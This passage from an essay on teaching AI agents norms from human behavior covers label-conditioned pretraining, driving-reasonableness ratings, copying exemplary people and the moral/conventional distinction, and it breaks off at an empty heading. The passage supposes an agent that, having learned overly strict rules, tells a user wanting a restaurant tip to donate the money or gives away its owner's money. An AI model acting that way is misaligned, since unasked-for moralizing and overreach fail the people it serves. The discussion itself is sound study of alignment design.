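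In the task on private information, using labels throughout training reduced the score for unwanted content to 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels covered only the second half. None of the methods made the models fully safe. When another model searched for prompts that provoked bad output, it was still finding worse ones after ten rounds. Training with labels also adds a risk, because the model learns the bad behavior and anyone who can set the label can ask for it.

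More recent work supports keeping some bad examples in the data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) mixed text from the forum 4chan into clean web text. Adding more toxic text made the model more toxic at first but, up to a point, less toxic after the researchers steered it away from toxicity. Filtering out toxic text also makes a model worse at recognizing toxicity. That ability is the closest thing these studies measure to predicting people's bad behavior.

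In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a warning marker into harmful passages in the training data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. As the model writes, a search procedure drops continuations likely to lead to the marker, so what the model learned about harmful text helps it avoid producing it. Harmful prompts succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. We can't attribute the whole drop to the marker, because the researchers also filtered the data, rewrote harmful text to explain its risks, and added examples of refusals.

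A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), varied when these measures began. With ordinary text generation, and before any further training, the least safe models were those trained only on safe text. The safest were trained on safe text first, with the rewritten passages, refusals and markers introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With the search procedure that avoids the marker, introducing the measures from the start worked best. These results count against simply removing bad examples, but they don't isolate the effect of labels.

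Removal can work when it is precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical content from training data and then tested how well developers could control the model's behavior on medical questions. Filtering individual tokens made control easier, while filtering whole documents made it harder. The paper attributes the benefit to the model's ability to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That may not carry over to norms, since a violation is often an ordinary action in the wrong situation, such as crossing a road on a red light.

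A label need not contain a judgment. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained a model on text labeled with the website it came from. Prompting the model with Wikipedia's address then made its text less toxic, although nobody had rated Wikipedia's sentences. The same prompt also reduced toxicity in a model trained without the labels, but by less. The model learns from the address what people write on that site, which is still a descriptive norm, but one from a more polite community.

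### Ratings of driving

Researchers who study driving have already collected judgments that could serve as weights. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, asked 65 experienced drivers which of two simulated drives through the same scene was more reasonable, and collected 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs. The car broke an average of four out of 14 rules per drive, such as staying in the lane and keeping clear of parked cars. It broke none in only 4% of drives, so most comparisons were between imperfect drives.

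The crowd often accepted a small violation to avoid a worse one. In one pair, all 14 raters preferred a car that briefly strayed onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed far too close to another vehicle. The experts' rulebook ranked the two drives the other way round because it gave priority to staying on the correct side. Overall, the rulebook's rankings matched the crowd's on 79% of the pairs it could compare, nearly as often as a typical rater's did (84%).

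Models trained on the ratings did about as well as the rulebook or slightly better, but made at least one alarming mistake. Two of them preferred hitting a pedestrian to hitting a car, although 29 of 34 raters chose the opposite. A learner can match most ratings and still get the most serious choices wrong, because a collision with a pedestrian counts as one comparison among many.

*ScenicRules* (2026) used the same ratings to test a different rulebook, which did not match people's judgments on about 20% of pairs. Agreement improved when the researchers changed the priority of the rules from scene to scene. In one scene, raters mostly wanted the car to hold its course instead of swerving to keep its distance from pedestrians, because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The weight for "too close to a pedestrian" therefore has to depend on the situation as well as the action.

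Helou and colleagues used the ratings to evaluate rules and models, not to train a car to drive. Their scenes also contained no stop signs or traffic lights, and speed is hard to judge from a simulation. *DriveCritic* (2025) comes closer to rating real demonstrations, since it compares recorded human driving with alternative paths through the same scene. In many of its cases, people drove cautiously for good reason but lost points under an automatic scoring rule. But a single expert made all the judgments, so they can't be used to measure how much people disagree.

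*DriveJudge* (2026) labels drives as reasonable or unreasonable. Crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck is reasonable, while running a red light is not. NAVSIM v2 penalizes neither if the human driver did the same, so labels like these could correct that benchmark. Weighted behavior cloning could also use them to select which violations to copy.

No published study appears to have weighted demonstrations by people's elicited moral approval, as distinct from skill or confidence. The toxicity scores in Korbak and colleagues' experiment come fairly close, because the classifier was trained on people's judgments of rude comments, but they cover only text and one kind of offense. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) collected numerical judgments of how moral various actions are, but its agents received them as rewards for choosing actions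 and had no human behavior to copy, so the experiment could not test whether approval corrects bad habits in the demonstrations.

A direct test would need recordings of people following and breaking a rule that most people endorse but break, such as waiting for the light at an empty crossing. One group of raters would score how skillfully each pedestrian crossed or waited, and another would score how acceptable the behavior was. Someone who looks both ways and crosses quickly on red might get a 5 for skill and a 2 for approval. Researchers could then train one agent on demonstrations weighted by skill and another on the same demonstrations weighted by approval, to see whether approval changes behavior in a way that skill ratings do not.

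## Can a learner copy only exemplary people?

Collecting an approval rating for every recorded action takes a lot of work. A designer could instead ask judges to pick out exemplars, meaning demonstrators they consider especially good, and train the agent on whatever those people do. At the red light, the designer would record only pedestrians known for good conduct, and the judges would not have to rate any crossings.

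### Persons like that

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski built a moral theory on this idea in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (2010). She starts from how words like "gold" refer to things. People talked about gold for millennia without knowing its atomic structure, because they could point to a sample and mean whatever was the same stuff as that. She argues that people can likewise point to someone they admire, such as Confucius or Francis of Assisi, define good persons as "persons like that", and investigate afterwards what makes them good.

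Zagzebski defines other moral terms by reference to the exemplar. A virtue is a trait we admire in that person. A right act is the one the exemplar would think the balance of reasons favors. A duty is an act the exemplar would feel guilty for not doing.

The theory should appeal to a designer who can't write a norm down but knows who follows it. But the last two definitions depend on what the exemplar thinks and feels, and a recording contains only what she does. If she believes in waiting for green but crosses on red when she is late, an agent that copies her will learn to cross on red, even though she would tell the designer, if asked, that people should wait.

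*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) formalizes part of the theory in a logic that a program can use. The learner admires another agent's action if the learner is pleased by it and believes it does more good than harm. After admiring an agent's actions n times, the learner treats that agent as an exemplar and looks for its traits. An exemplar has a trait if it performs the same type of action in at least m situations. For instance, a learner that sees an exemplar tell the truth to Jack and to Jill generalizes to telling the truth to everyone.

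In a small marketplace simulation, an agent truthfully reported that one of its items was new and another was old. A second agent learned a form of honesty from this and gave an accurate answer about a different item. The researchers had specified that the second agent considered the first an exemplar, so the simulation tested copying but not choosing whom to copy.

These definitions don't work well for people who sometimes break a norm, because they depend only on how often someone does a thing, not on how often the same person does the opposite. Suppose n and m are both 5, and the learner admires waiting at red lights. A pedestrian who waits at 95 lights and crosses at 5 is an exemplar with two traits, waiting on red and crossing on red, and the learner acquires both. A pedestrian who waits at 30 lights and crosses at 70 is also an exemplar. Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that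 their model does not yet handle uncertainty.

### The five-star driver

Tesla trained its driving network on videos from customers' cars that labelers had graded as good driving. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage about this from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk. Musk told the labelers to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do". Dhaval Shroff, who worked on the network, said it would not merely drive like the average person because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well".

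On this account, labelers selected actions, so they could choose a good clip from a bad driver. The Robot Report says instead that Tesla employees identified the best drivers and trained the system to drive like them. Musk's instruction combines the two approaches, because labelers judged each clip by what an imagined person would do. This standard resembles Zagzebski's definition of a right act. It also lets labelers judge situations that no especially good driver in the data faced.

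The result depends on which driver the labelers imagine. Uber passengers rate the ride, and few would take away a star for a gentle rolling stop, so a labeler who imagines a highly rated Uber driver may well approve the rolling stops that nearly everyone makes.

### Forty exemplars among 135

Even fairly good judges can select poor data when exemplars are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pedestrians wait at 95% of red lights, and the other 950 wait at 30%. The judges pick 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, which gives them 40 exemplars and 95 ordinary people. The share of waiting in the selected data is

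(40 × 0.95 + 95 × 0.30) / 135 = 49%.

The judges classified about 90% of the pedestrians correctly, yet an agent that clones the people they picked as exemplary waits only half the time, compared with 33% without any selection. For the agent to wait 90% of the time, the judges could wrongly pick only about three of the 950 ordinary people.

A designer could ask several panels to judge the same pedestrians and keep only the ones every panel picks. If the panels make their mistakes independently, this works very well.

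| Demonstrators | Exemplars | Ordinary people | Share of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 950 | 33% |
| Picked by one panel | 40 | 95 | 49% |
| Picked by two panels | 32 | about 10 | 80% |
| Picked by three panels | about 26 | about 1 | 93% |

But judges who rely on reputation will tend to make the same mistakes. A charming man who crosses on every red light may fool all three panels, and if the panels always agree, the second and third add no information.

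### Do ethics professors behave better?

Ethics professors think about right and wrong for a living, but they may be no better as exemplars than other philosophers. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) pooled 17 measures of professors' conduct, such as whether they voted, paid conference fees, answered students' emails and left trash in meeting rooms. Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favor to 0.8 points against them.

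Most of these measures concern minor duties and courtesies, and Schwitzgebel and Rust accept that ethicists may behave better in ways they did not examine, such as speaking gently to their children. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose exemplars by profession.

This is weaker evidence against choosing exemplary people by reputation, because ethicists don't have an especially good reputation. When the researchers asked people at a philosophy conference, only 35% thought that ethicists behaved better than other philosophers. In another group, who compared particular colleagues, 44% rated the ethicist higher than a colleague in metaphysics or epistemology and 30% rated the ethicist lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

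People's descriptions of their own behavior are also unreliable. According to BioEdge (2025), professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered 64% of those the researchers sent, only slightly more than the roughly 60% answered by professors in general.

People's stated principles are also a less reliable guide to their conduct than one might hope. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with only 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of professors outside philosophy who had. If none of the ethicists who objected to meat had eaten it at that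 meal, more than nine in ten of the other ethicists must have. A learner would find out much more about the ethicists' norm by asking them than by watching them eat.

Admiration can also go disastrously wrong. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, points out that admiration for Hitler helped bring about the Second World War and the Holocaust. Zagzebski trusts admiration only after people have reflected on it and it has withstood others' criticism, though she conceded in 2010 that a whole community could still be wrong about whom to admire.

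She was more confident in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013), where she argued that people cannot be mistaken about most of their exemplars. If a group routinely calls brutal and greedy people good, she wrote, it means something different by "good" than we do. She may be right about what the word means, but that doesn't help the designer, because an agent that copied that group's exemplars would still be brutal and greedy.

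### Situations that good people avoid

In the same article, Zagzebski discusses someone who makes two conflicting promises, lies to get out of one, and then finds that keeping the other would require another lie. Asking what an exemplar would do doesn't help, because an exemplar would never have gotten into this situation.

Recordings of exemplary drivers similarly contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. Suppose ordinary drivers get too close to the car ahead and then drop back ten times an hour, while exemplary drivers do so once every ten hours. Recording 1,000 ordinary drivers for an hour each would capture 10,000 recoveries, but recording 40 exemplary drivers for an hour each would capture about four. A model trained to copy the 40 exemplary drivers would therefore have hardly any examples of how to get back when it strays from their path.

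Zagzebski replies that moral improvement comes in stages. A person should first imitate people somewhat better than he is, and try to acquire an exemplar's traits before copying her acts. The designer of a driving agent could add examples of ordinary drivers recovering from mistakes to the training data, or have an exemplary driver take over whenever the agent makes a mistake and record what she does.

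That should work for following distance, but it is less clear how it would work for the promises. An exemplar who took over would not have broken any promises herself, so she could not show how to apologize for breaking one. A learner that had acquired honesty as a trait would at least stop lying, but it might still not know which promise to keep.

### More than duty

An admired person may do far more than others expect of her. Suppose an exemplar waits at 95% of red lights and picks up strangers' litter on 95% of her walks. A learner that clones her behavior does both equally often. A method that infers rules from her behavior could conclude that walking past litter is as wrong as crossing on red, though most people would call picking up litter kind but optional.

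An overly strict rule does little harm if it only leads the agent to pick up litter itself. It does more harm if it leads the agent to give away its owner's money as freely as a saint gives away her own, or to mark down every employee who doesn't stay late to help a colleague.

Zagzebski's definition of duty is meant to draw this line, since an exemplar would presumably not feel guilty about leaving some litter behind. Birondo (2017), in *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, a review of her book of the same name, quotes a later version of the definition, which adds that exemplars would blame others for not doing the act. This is an improvement, because conscientious people often feel guilty about things they would never blame anyone else for. But a recording of the exemplar's walk contains neither guilt nor blame. The designer would have to ask the exemplar what she would blame others for, and her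 answer would be a judgment of approval rather than a demonstration.

In *Moral Saints*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (1982) doubts that moral perfection is a good ideal. She defines a moral saint as someone whose "every action is as morally good as possible", and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints. One of her reasons, as Sider summarizes it for students in *Wolf on Moral Saints*, is that extreme moral virtues tend to crowd out other good qualities. Wolf is writing about how to live, not what duty requires, but her argument also applies to the choice of exemplars. An assistant that learned only from moral saints might tell a user who wants a restaurant recommendation, and may not want moral advice, that the money would do more good as a donation.

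Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints are not bland. He finds it easier to think of Francis of Assisi as eccentric than as lacking individuality, and says that saints tend to have an exceptional capacity for joy. This is a good defense of saints, but their individuality makes them harder to copy. A learner with recordings of Francis would have to work out which of his unusual habits were part of his goodness.

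### Good in one respect

An admirable person can have serious faults. Leopold Socha, one of Zagzebski's exemplars, was a sewer inspector in Nazi-occupied Poland who risked his life to hide people in the sewers for months and bring them food. He was also a former thief, and Birondo notes that at first he helped only because the people he hid paid him. Zagzebski admires his courage, and on her view a person who is admirable in some respect is worth imitating in that respect, but a learner that copied everything Socha did might learn to steal.

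The designer therefore needs different exemplars for different kinds of conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust found a hint that good conduct can be specific to one area. Audiences at ethics sessions left as much trash behind as other audiences, but at sessions on environmental ethics only 3% of people left any, compared with 12% elsewhere. But the 3% is two people out of 67, and with so many measures a few differences will arise by chance.

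A learner that copied only people who are exemplary in every respect would have very few people to copy. If 5% of people are exemplary drivers, 5% are exemplary colleagues and 5% are exemplary neighbors, and these qualities are unrelated, only one person in 8,000 has all three. More people will have all three if the qualities tend to go together.

### Does the choice presuppose the norm?

Judges who pick exemplars must already have some idea of what good conduct is. In the logic of Govindarajulu and colleagues, the learner can't admire anything without a utility function that scores the effects of actions, and the researchers leave open where this function comes from. If the designer has to supply it, it already contains much of what the learner was supposed to learn.

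Zagzebski can reply that people recognize a good person without being able to say what makes her good, just as they could recognize gold without knowing any chemistry. That seems right about human judges, and it means nobody has to write the norm down. But the learner still depends on the judges' approval, and judges who share a bias will probably admire people who share it too.

Exemplars can add information about conduct that the judges never considered. If judges choose a woman for her honesty at work, the learner can also observe how she treats cyclists. This helps only if people who behave well where the judges can see them also tend to behave well elsewhere, and Socha's case shows that they may not.

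Judges who can observe the relevant conduct directly will choose much better. Suppose they watch all 1,000 pedestrians at five red lights and keep those who wait every time. They will keep about 39 exemplars and two ordinary people, and the group will wait at 91% of later lights. But this test works only if the judges already know that waiting is right, and in that case they hardly need exemplars. They could keep the recordings of people waiting, which contain no crossings.

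### Selecting people or selecting actions

Judges also make mistakes about actions. Suppose each of the 1,000 pedestrians comes to 100 red lights, and judges keep 80% of the waits and 10% of the crossings, the same error rates as before. Waiting now makes up 80% of the selected data, up from 49% when judges selected people. Selecting actions works better here because a third of all actions are waits, while only one person in 20 is an exemplar.

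It also requires 100 times as many judgments. A designer can avoid most of them by selecting people first and then judging only what those people did.

| What the judges select | Judgments needed | Share of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 33% |
| People | 1,000 | 49% |
| Actions | 100,000 | 80% |
| People, then their actions | 14,500 | 89% |

The last row assumes that judges are no more lenient toward people who have been through the first selection, but they may well excuse a crossing by someone they admire.

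Selecting actions works better than selecting people when a single recording shows whether someone broke the norm, as when a driver runs a red light. It also works better when hardly anyone complies consistently. If only 0.5% of drivers stop fully at stop signs, the most admired drivers probably roll through them too, but a designer can still collect the few full stops. Selecting actions is also better for collecting recoveries from mistakes, because most of them come from people who are not exemplars.

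Selecting people works better than judging single actions when a fault appears only in a pattern of decisions, as hiring bias does. A designer can compare how often each recruiter hires equally qualified applicants from different groups, and copy only the recruiters who treat them alike. Knowing the person also helps when a recording doesn't show why someone acted. If a nurse whom her colleagues trust lets a visitor stay after hours, she probably has a good reason, but a rater who sees only the clip would discard the clip as a violation.

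## Can observed behavior show whether a rule is moral or merely conventional?

A nurse sends visitors home at eight and never hits a patient. An agent that copied her would do the same, but the two rules she follows differ. It would be fine for her to let visitors stay until nine if the hospital extended visiting hours, but most people would say that hitting patients was still wrong even if the hospital allowed it. The psychologist Elliot Turiel calls the rule against hitting moral, because it holds whatever an authority says, and the rule about visiting hours conventional, because authority or agreement can change it.

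"Moral" here means the opposite of "non-moral", not of "immoral", so a person can hold a moral rule that is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* notes that researchers sometimes write as if showing that a judgment is moral also shows it is true.

### Swings and pajamas

Turiel's teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, thought that young children understand wrong behavior simply as behavior that gets punished, and learn to separate morality from convention only later. Starting in the 1970s, Turiel and his colleagues tested this by telling children about familiar offenses, such as pushing another child off a swing or wearing pajamas to school. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, list four things that researchers using this task try to find out:

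- Seriousness: is the act wrong, and how bad is it?
- Dependence on authority: would it be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
- Generality: would it also be wrong in other places and at other times?
- Justification: why is it wrong?

Children typically said that hitting or pushing was serious, that it would be wrong anywhere and even without a rule, and that it was wrong because it hurt someone. They considered offenses like wearing pajamas less serious, and acceptable if the teacher allowed them or another school had different rules. An early study by Judith Smetana (1981) found this pattern in preschool children, and most children show it by age four. Later studies found it in adults, in autistic children and in several countries.

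This was strong evidence against Kohlberg's view, because the children did not treat all rules alike. It was weaker evidence about the boundary between moral and conventional rules, because the researchers had chosen offenses they considered clear cases.

Religious rules were less clearly moral or conventional. Larry Nucci and Turiel (1993) found that Orthodox Jewish children thought various religious rules would hold whatever an authority said, but did not apply everywhere. Someone who keeps kosher can think, without contradiction, that no rabbi could permit pork and that her Christian neighbor may eat it. So a learner can't infer how widely a rule applies from whether an authority could change it.

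### Fish, haircuts and dead pets

Turiel held that moral rules concern harm, justice or rights. Richard Shweder and colleagues (1987) challenged this by comparing Hindus living around an old temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Christians and Jews living near the University of Chicago. Both groups judged it morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. But the Indian participants also condemned a widow who regularly ate fish, and a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died. Their answers suggested that they saw these acts as serious moral offenses, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with them.

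Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the groups disagreed about facts. The Indian participants believed the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also believed eating fish would arouse the widow, who might then have sex and offend her husband's spirit, causing great suffering. On this view, people in both cities had a moral rule against causing suffering but disagreed about what causes it.

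Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) tried to rule out such beliefs by asking participants whether anyone was hurt. Their stories included a family that ate its dog after a car had killed it. People in Recife, a poorer city in northern Brazil, were more likely to treat such acts as moral offenses than people in Philadelphia. People in Porto Alegre, in the south, fell in between. Social class made a bigger difference than city, and poorer participants in all three cities were more likely to treat the acts as moral offenses.

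The study did not settle the matter, because it left out Turiel's question about authority. It used his criterion of whether the act would be wrong in another country, but it also asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, which is not one of his criteria. Turiel's colleagues reject punishment as a test because people punish both moral and conventional offenses. Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues avoided this problem in studies published in 2016 and 2020. They asked about harm and used questions close to Turiel's, and participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless.

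Turiel's own group found something similar in a 1991 study of American high school and college students. Many said that incest was wrong in every country, regardless of the law. They justified this by appealing to custom or what is natural or normal, and typically did not mention harm. Turiel and his co-authors chose not to call these judgments moral, which keeps the definition intact but makes it partly a matter of terminology.

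The philosopher Shaun Nichols suggested that strong emotion explains the pattern better than harm does. In his experiment, participants tended to think it was wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water glass before drinking from it, even if the hosts had said that anyone could do it. But when Edward Royzman and his colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of participants said the spitting affected the other guests badly, and these participants were more likely to object despite the hosts' permission.

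*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* suggests that perceived harm may underlie moral judgment in general. It notes that people have cited harm when condemning things as different as vaccinations and reading *Harry Potter*. But people may sometimes look for a harm after deciding they dislike something, so citing one doesn't prove that they perceived it before they judged.

### Harmful acts with permission

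Kelly and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether harmful acts are always judged according to the moral pattern. Nearly all the harmful acts in earlier studies were ones that happen in a schoolyard, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They recruited 1,635 adult volunteers online, and each read two versions of one of nine stories, so about 180 people judged each story. In one story, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and the principal forbid spanking in one version and allow it in the other. In another story, a sergeant physically abuses elite commandos during mock interrogations, which the Pentagon has banned in only one of the versions.

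The table shows the percentage of participants who said the act was OK. Of those who objected to the act when it was banned, at least the share in the last column accepted it when there was no ban.

| Act | OK when forbidden | OK when not forbidden | Objectors who changed their answer (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 9 | 58 | 54 |
| Hitting | 14 | 52 | 44 |
| Spanking a pupil | 5 | 44 | 41 |
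| Whipping a sailor | 6 | 22 | 17 |
| Abusing prisoners | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Pulling hair | 4 | 14 | 10 |

Many people evidently thought that permission could make a harmful act acceptable, which contradicts the claim that harmful acts reliably get the moral pattern. But in four of the six stories, most people objected even when nobody had forbidden the act, and about 85% did so for abusing prisoners and pulling hair. The order in which people read the two versions also affected their answers in most of the stories, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret this.

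The study also tested generality. Many participants accepted an officer's whipping of a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. For slavery, 11% said it was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% said so of the American South. That difference is statistically reliable but small, and 89% condemned slavery even where it was an ordinary institution.

Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2015) asked such questions in seven societies and found that people judged harmful offenses less bad when they had happened long ago or far away. This is weaker evidence against Turiel than a change from "wrong" to "OK" would be, because a person can think an old crime less bad and still think it wrong.

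Defenders of the distinction can reply that permitting a harmful act changes more than the rule against it. Commandos who sign up for a course that officially includes rough interrogations may have agreed to them. Someone who considers spanking good discipline may have objected only to the teacher's disobedience, not to the harm. Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa (2016) replied to Fessler's group that moral judgments do not depend on time and place when people see an injustice. Fessler's group answered that the critics had misunderstood their claim.

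The finding that young children treat hitting differently from breaking a rule about pajamas has held up well, as has the more general point that people think permission would excuse some violations but not others. The evidence does not support assuming that the four answers always occur together. Whether every culture limits morality to matters of harm is still open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls for more careful studies. For each rule in each community, a learner would do better to ask separately whether the rule depends on authority and how generally it applies, rather than try to label it moral or conventional.

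### The same record in two towns

Suppose a learner has a complete record of what people in a community do but cannot question them. An argument with three premises suggests that it can't tell which of their rules are moral:

1. Moral and conventional rules differ in how people would judge a violation if an authority allowed it or if it happened elsewhere.
2. A record of behavior covers only conditions that actually occurred.
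3. Two communities could behave alike under those conditions and still differ in how they would judge violations under others.

Suppose that in two towns, Alder and Birch, guests take off their shoes at the door. In each town, the record contains 1,000 visits. On 970 of them the guest took off his shoes, and on the other 30 the host scolded him for not doing so. People in Alder see this as a custom that any host can waive. People in Birch believe that shoes bring sickness into a house, and that wearing them indoors is wrong whatever the host says. No host in either town has ever told a guest he could keep his shoes on. The two records are the same, so a learner that starts out 50% sure that a town's rule is moral will still be 50% sure after a million such visits.

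Even if the learner knows that everyone in both towns endorses the rule, it may still not know whether the rule is moral or merely conventional. In the red light example, by contrast, the learner didn't know whether people endorsed the rule.

Communities can behave alike and judge differently. Presumably very few people in Philadelphia or Recife eat their dogs, but Haidt's group found that people in the two cities differed in how they judged a family that did. Research on psychopaths suggests that people can also judge alike and behave very differently. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 prisoners a modified version of a task that tests whether people distinguish moral from conventional offenses, and the prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. James Blair had reported in 1995, however, that ten psychopathic offenders did not make the distinction.

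Kelly and colleagues' results complicate the premise that people judge violations of moral and conventional rules differently. If people think that permission excuses hitting but not hair pulling, the learner can't predict their judgments from harm alone. That makes inference from behavior harder, since the learner has to work out each judgment separately.

The claim about the record is the easiest to attack, because conditions do sometimes change. Suppose that when a host tells guests to keep their shoes on, 90% of guests in Alder do so, compared with 10% in Birch. Each guest who keeps his shoes on multiplies the odds that the rule is conventional by 9, so three such guests bring the odds to 729 to 1. But guests in Birch may go along with a host to be polite. If half of them would, each guest multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and the learner needs 12 guests to pass 729 to 1. Hosts in Birch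 would also rarely tell guests to keep their shoes on, since they share the belief about sickness.

### When Sweden changed sides

Early on September 3, 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Voters had rejected the idea by a large majority in a 1955 referendum, but drivers changed sides anyway. A learner with traffic records from before and after that morning could see that an authority had changed the rule and that people then followed the new one. This is good evidence that the choice of side is conventional.

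Such evidence is less useful for other rules. People may follow an authority even when they think it is wrong. If a school allowed spanking and more teachers began to spank, a learner could not conclude that those teachers saw the old ban as a mere convention, because some might fear losing their jobs. Governments also change conventions much more readily than they suspend rules against assault. Most natural experiments in a record will therefore concern conventional rules, and a rule that has never changed may be moral or a convention that nobody has had a reason to change.

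The lesson of the Swedish case also depends on how the learner describes the rule. The 1967 switch replaced "drive on the left" overnight but kept "don't steer into oncoming traffic" in force. A driver who stubbornly drove on the left the next day would have both broken a convention and endangered lives. Olson (2022) similarly says in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that conventions like driving on the right can become moral norms, because there are moral reasons to coordinate. A learner that concluded from the switch that driving on the wrong side only breaches a convention would be making a dangerous mistake.

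Travelers' behavior can be evidence of whether they think a rule applies everywhere. A Swede who drives on the left in Britain and on the right at home evidently thinks each rule is local. Someone who refuses to hit children in a country where most parents do probably thinks her rule applies there too. But differences between places do not alone show that a rule is conventional. Turiel's reply to Shweder implies that widows in Chicago and Bhubaneswar may eat different food because people in the two cities disagree about the effects of eating fish.

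### Penalties, guilt and repair

The severity of a penalty gives a learner only a rough clue to whether a rule is moral. People often punish moral offenses more severely than breaches of convention, but communities can punish those breaches harshly too. In an unpublished study cited by the philosopher David Shoemaker, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker compared moral and conventional offenses that children considered equally serious. The children did not distinguish the two kinds by whether an act's wrongness depended on a rule, or by the reasons they gave for their judgments. If that result is right, some of the difference found in earlier studies may have come from comparing serious offenses with trivial ones.

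Pointless rules can carry the same penalties as useful ones. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues (2019) call them silly rules. They simulated groups that depend on members' confidence in enforcement. Groups with silly rules that imposed little burden survived shocks to that confidence better, because members had more opportunities to see whether the group still enforced its rules.

In the berry simulation by Köster and colleagues, the penalties don't reveal which ban is useful, and an agent's own experience reveals little more. The poison takes effect 100 steps after the agent eats a poisonous berry, and by then the agent has usually eaten many others. Without any ban, the agents never learned to avoid the poison.

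The distinction between useful and silly rules is not the same as the one between moral and conventional rules. A ban on eating a poisonous berry is useful, but it may be a matter of prudence rather than morality because it mainly protects the eater. Still, the two distinctions are hard to learn from behavior for a similar reason, which is that the learner sees the sanction and has to infer the reason for it. Asking people may not help either. Köster and colleagues describe a tradition in some Latin American groups of adding ash to the pot when cooking maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease, but people who follow the tradition generally can't explain it except as a tradition. A learner that relied on their explanations would class the practice as a mere convention.

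Guilt and repair are better clues to whether a rule is moral than punishment is. Someone who breaks a neighbor's window usually apologizes and pays for the glass, while someone who wears the wrong clothes to a wedding may just go home and change. When an offender tries to make amends to a particular person, the learner has reason to think the offender harmed that person.

Repair doesn't show whether the harm depends on the custom. The dinner guest who spat in his glass might apologize to the others at the table, but he would have no reason to apologize in a group where nobody minded spitting. Royzman and his co-authors distinguish such harms from intrinsic ones, such as a puppy's pain when someone tortures it, which would be just as bad if the whole community approved. To tell the two kinds apart, a learner has to know what would happen under a different custom, information that was missing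 in Alder and Birch.

Joel Leibo, one of Köster's co-authors, and others have since doubted that moral rules are a separate kind. The berry simulation already omits the distinction, since acts in it are either punishable or not. The philosopher Joseph Heath has also argued that many of his colleagues welcomed Turiel's work because they did not want morality to be just part of culture. These doubts matter for the theory of norms, but even if "moral" is only a name for norms that people hold especially dear, an agent still needs to know which violations people would condemn after someone in charge had permitted them.

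### What people say, and how many agree

Speech is also behavior, and it can reveal whether people treat a rule as moral or conventional when their other actions don't. Parents who say "you hurt her" and "we don't do that here" give different reasons, and a child who hears both thousands of times could learn a lot about which rules depend on the place. A learner whose data includes people's answers to Turiel's questions has nearly been told which rules those people consider moral. The argument about the two towns therefore applies to a learner that sees only what people do, such as one trained on traffic video, but not to one that can read or listen.

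People's answers are still imperfect evidence. Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2014) found that people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. They suggest that imagining a different custom takes effort, and that some people answer about their own culture instead. They also use this to explain why Haidt's poorer participants moralized more, but that explanation is speculative because they did not compare social classes themselves.

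A learner might instead look at how many people agree. In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols argues that consensus is reasonable evidence that a claim about right and wrong holds universally, and that widespread disagreement is evidence that it holds only relative to a group. Suppose ten people each say whether an act is wrong. If there is a single right answer, each person finds it 90% of the time. If there isn't, each is equally likely to say "wrong" or "not wrong". When all ten agree, the odds are about 180 to 1 in favor of a single right answer, and when they split six to four, the odds are about 36 to 1 against it.

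The calculation treats the ten opinions as independent, but people who live together learn their rules from one another. Nearly every Swede in 1966 would have said that drivers should keep left. A learner that treated their opinions as independent would have concluded that keeping left was a universal rule, a year before Sweden switched to driving on the right. Sampling people from many countries would fix that mistake, but the learner could still take a widespread convention for a universal rule. For example, red means stop almost everywhere, but governments could agree on another color.

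Disagreement about a rule can also wrongly suggest that the rule is merely conventional. People in the past disagreed about slavery, but most participants in Kelly and colleagues' study did not conclude that it had been acceptable where people accepted it.

### When an agent confuses the kinds

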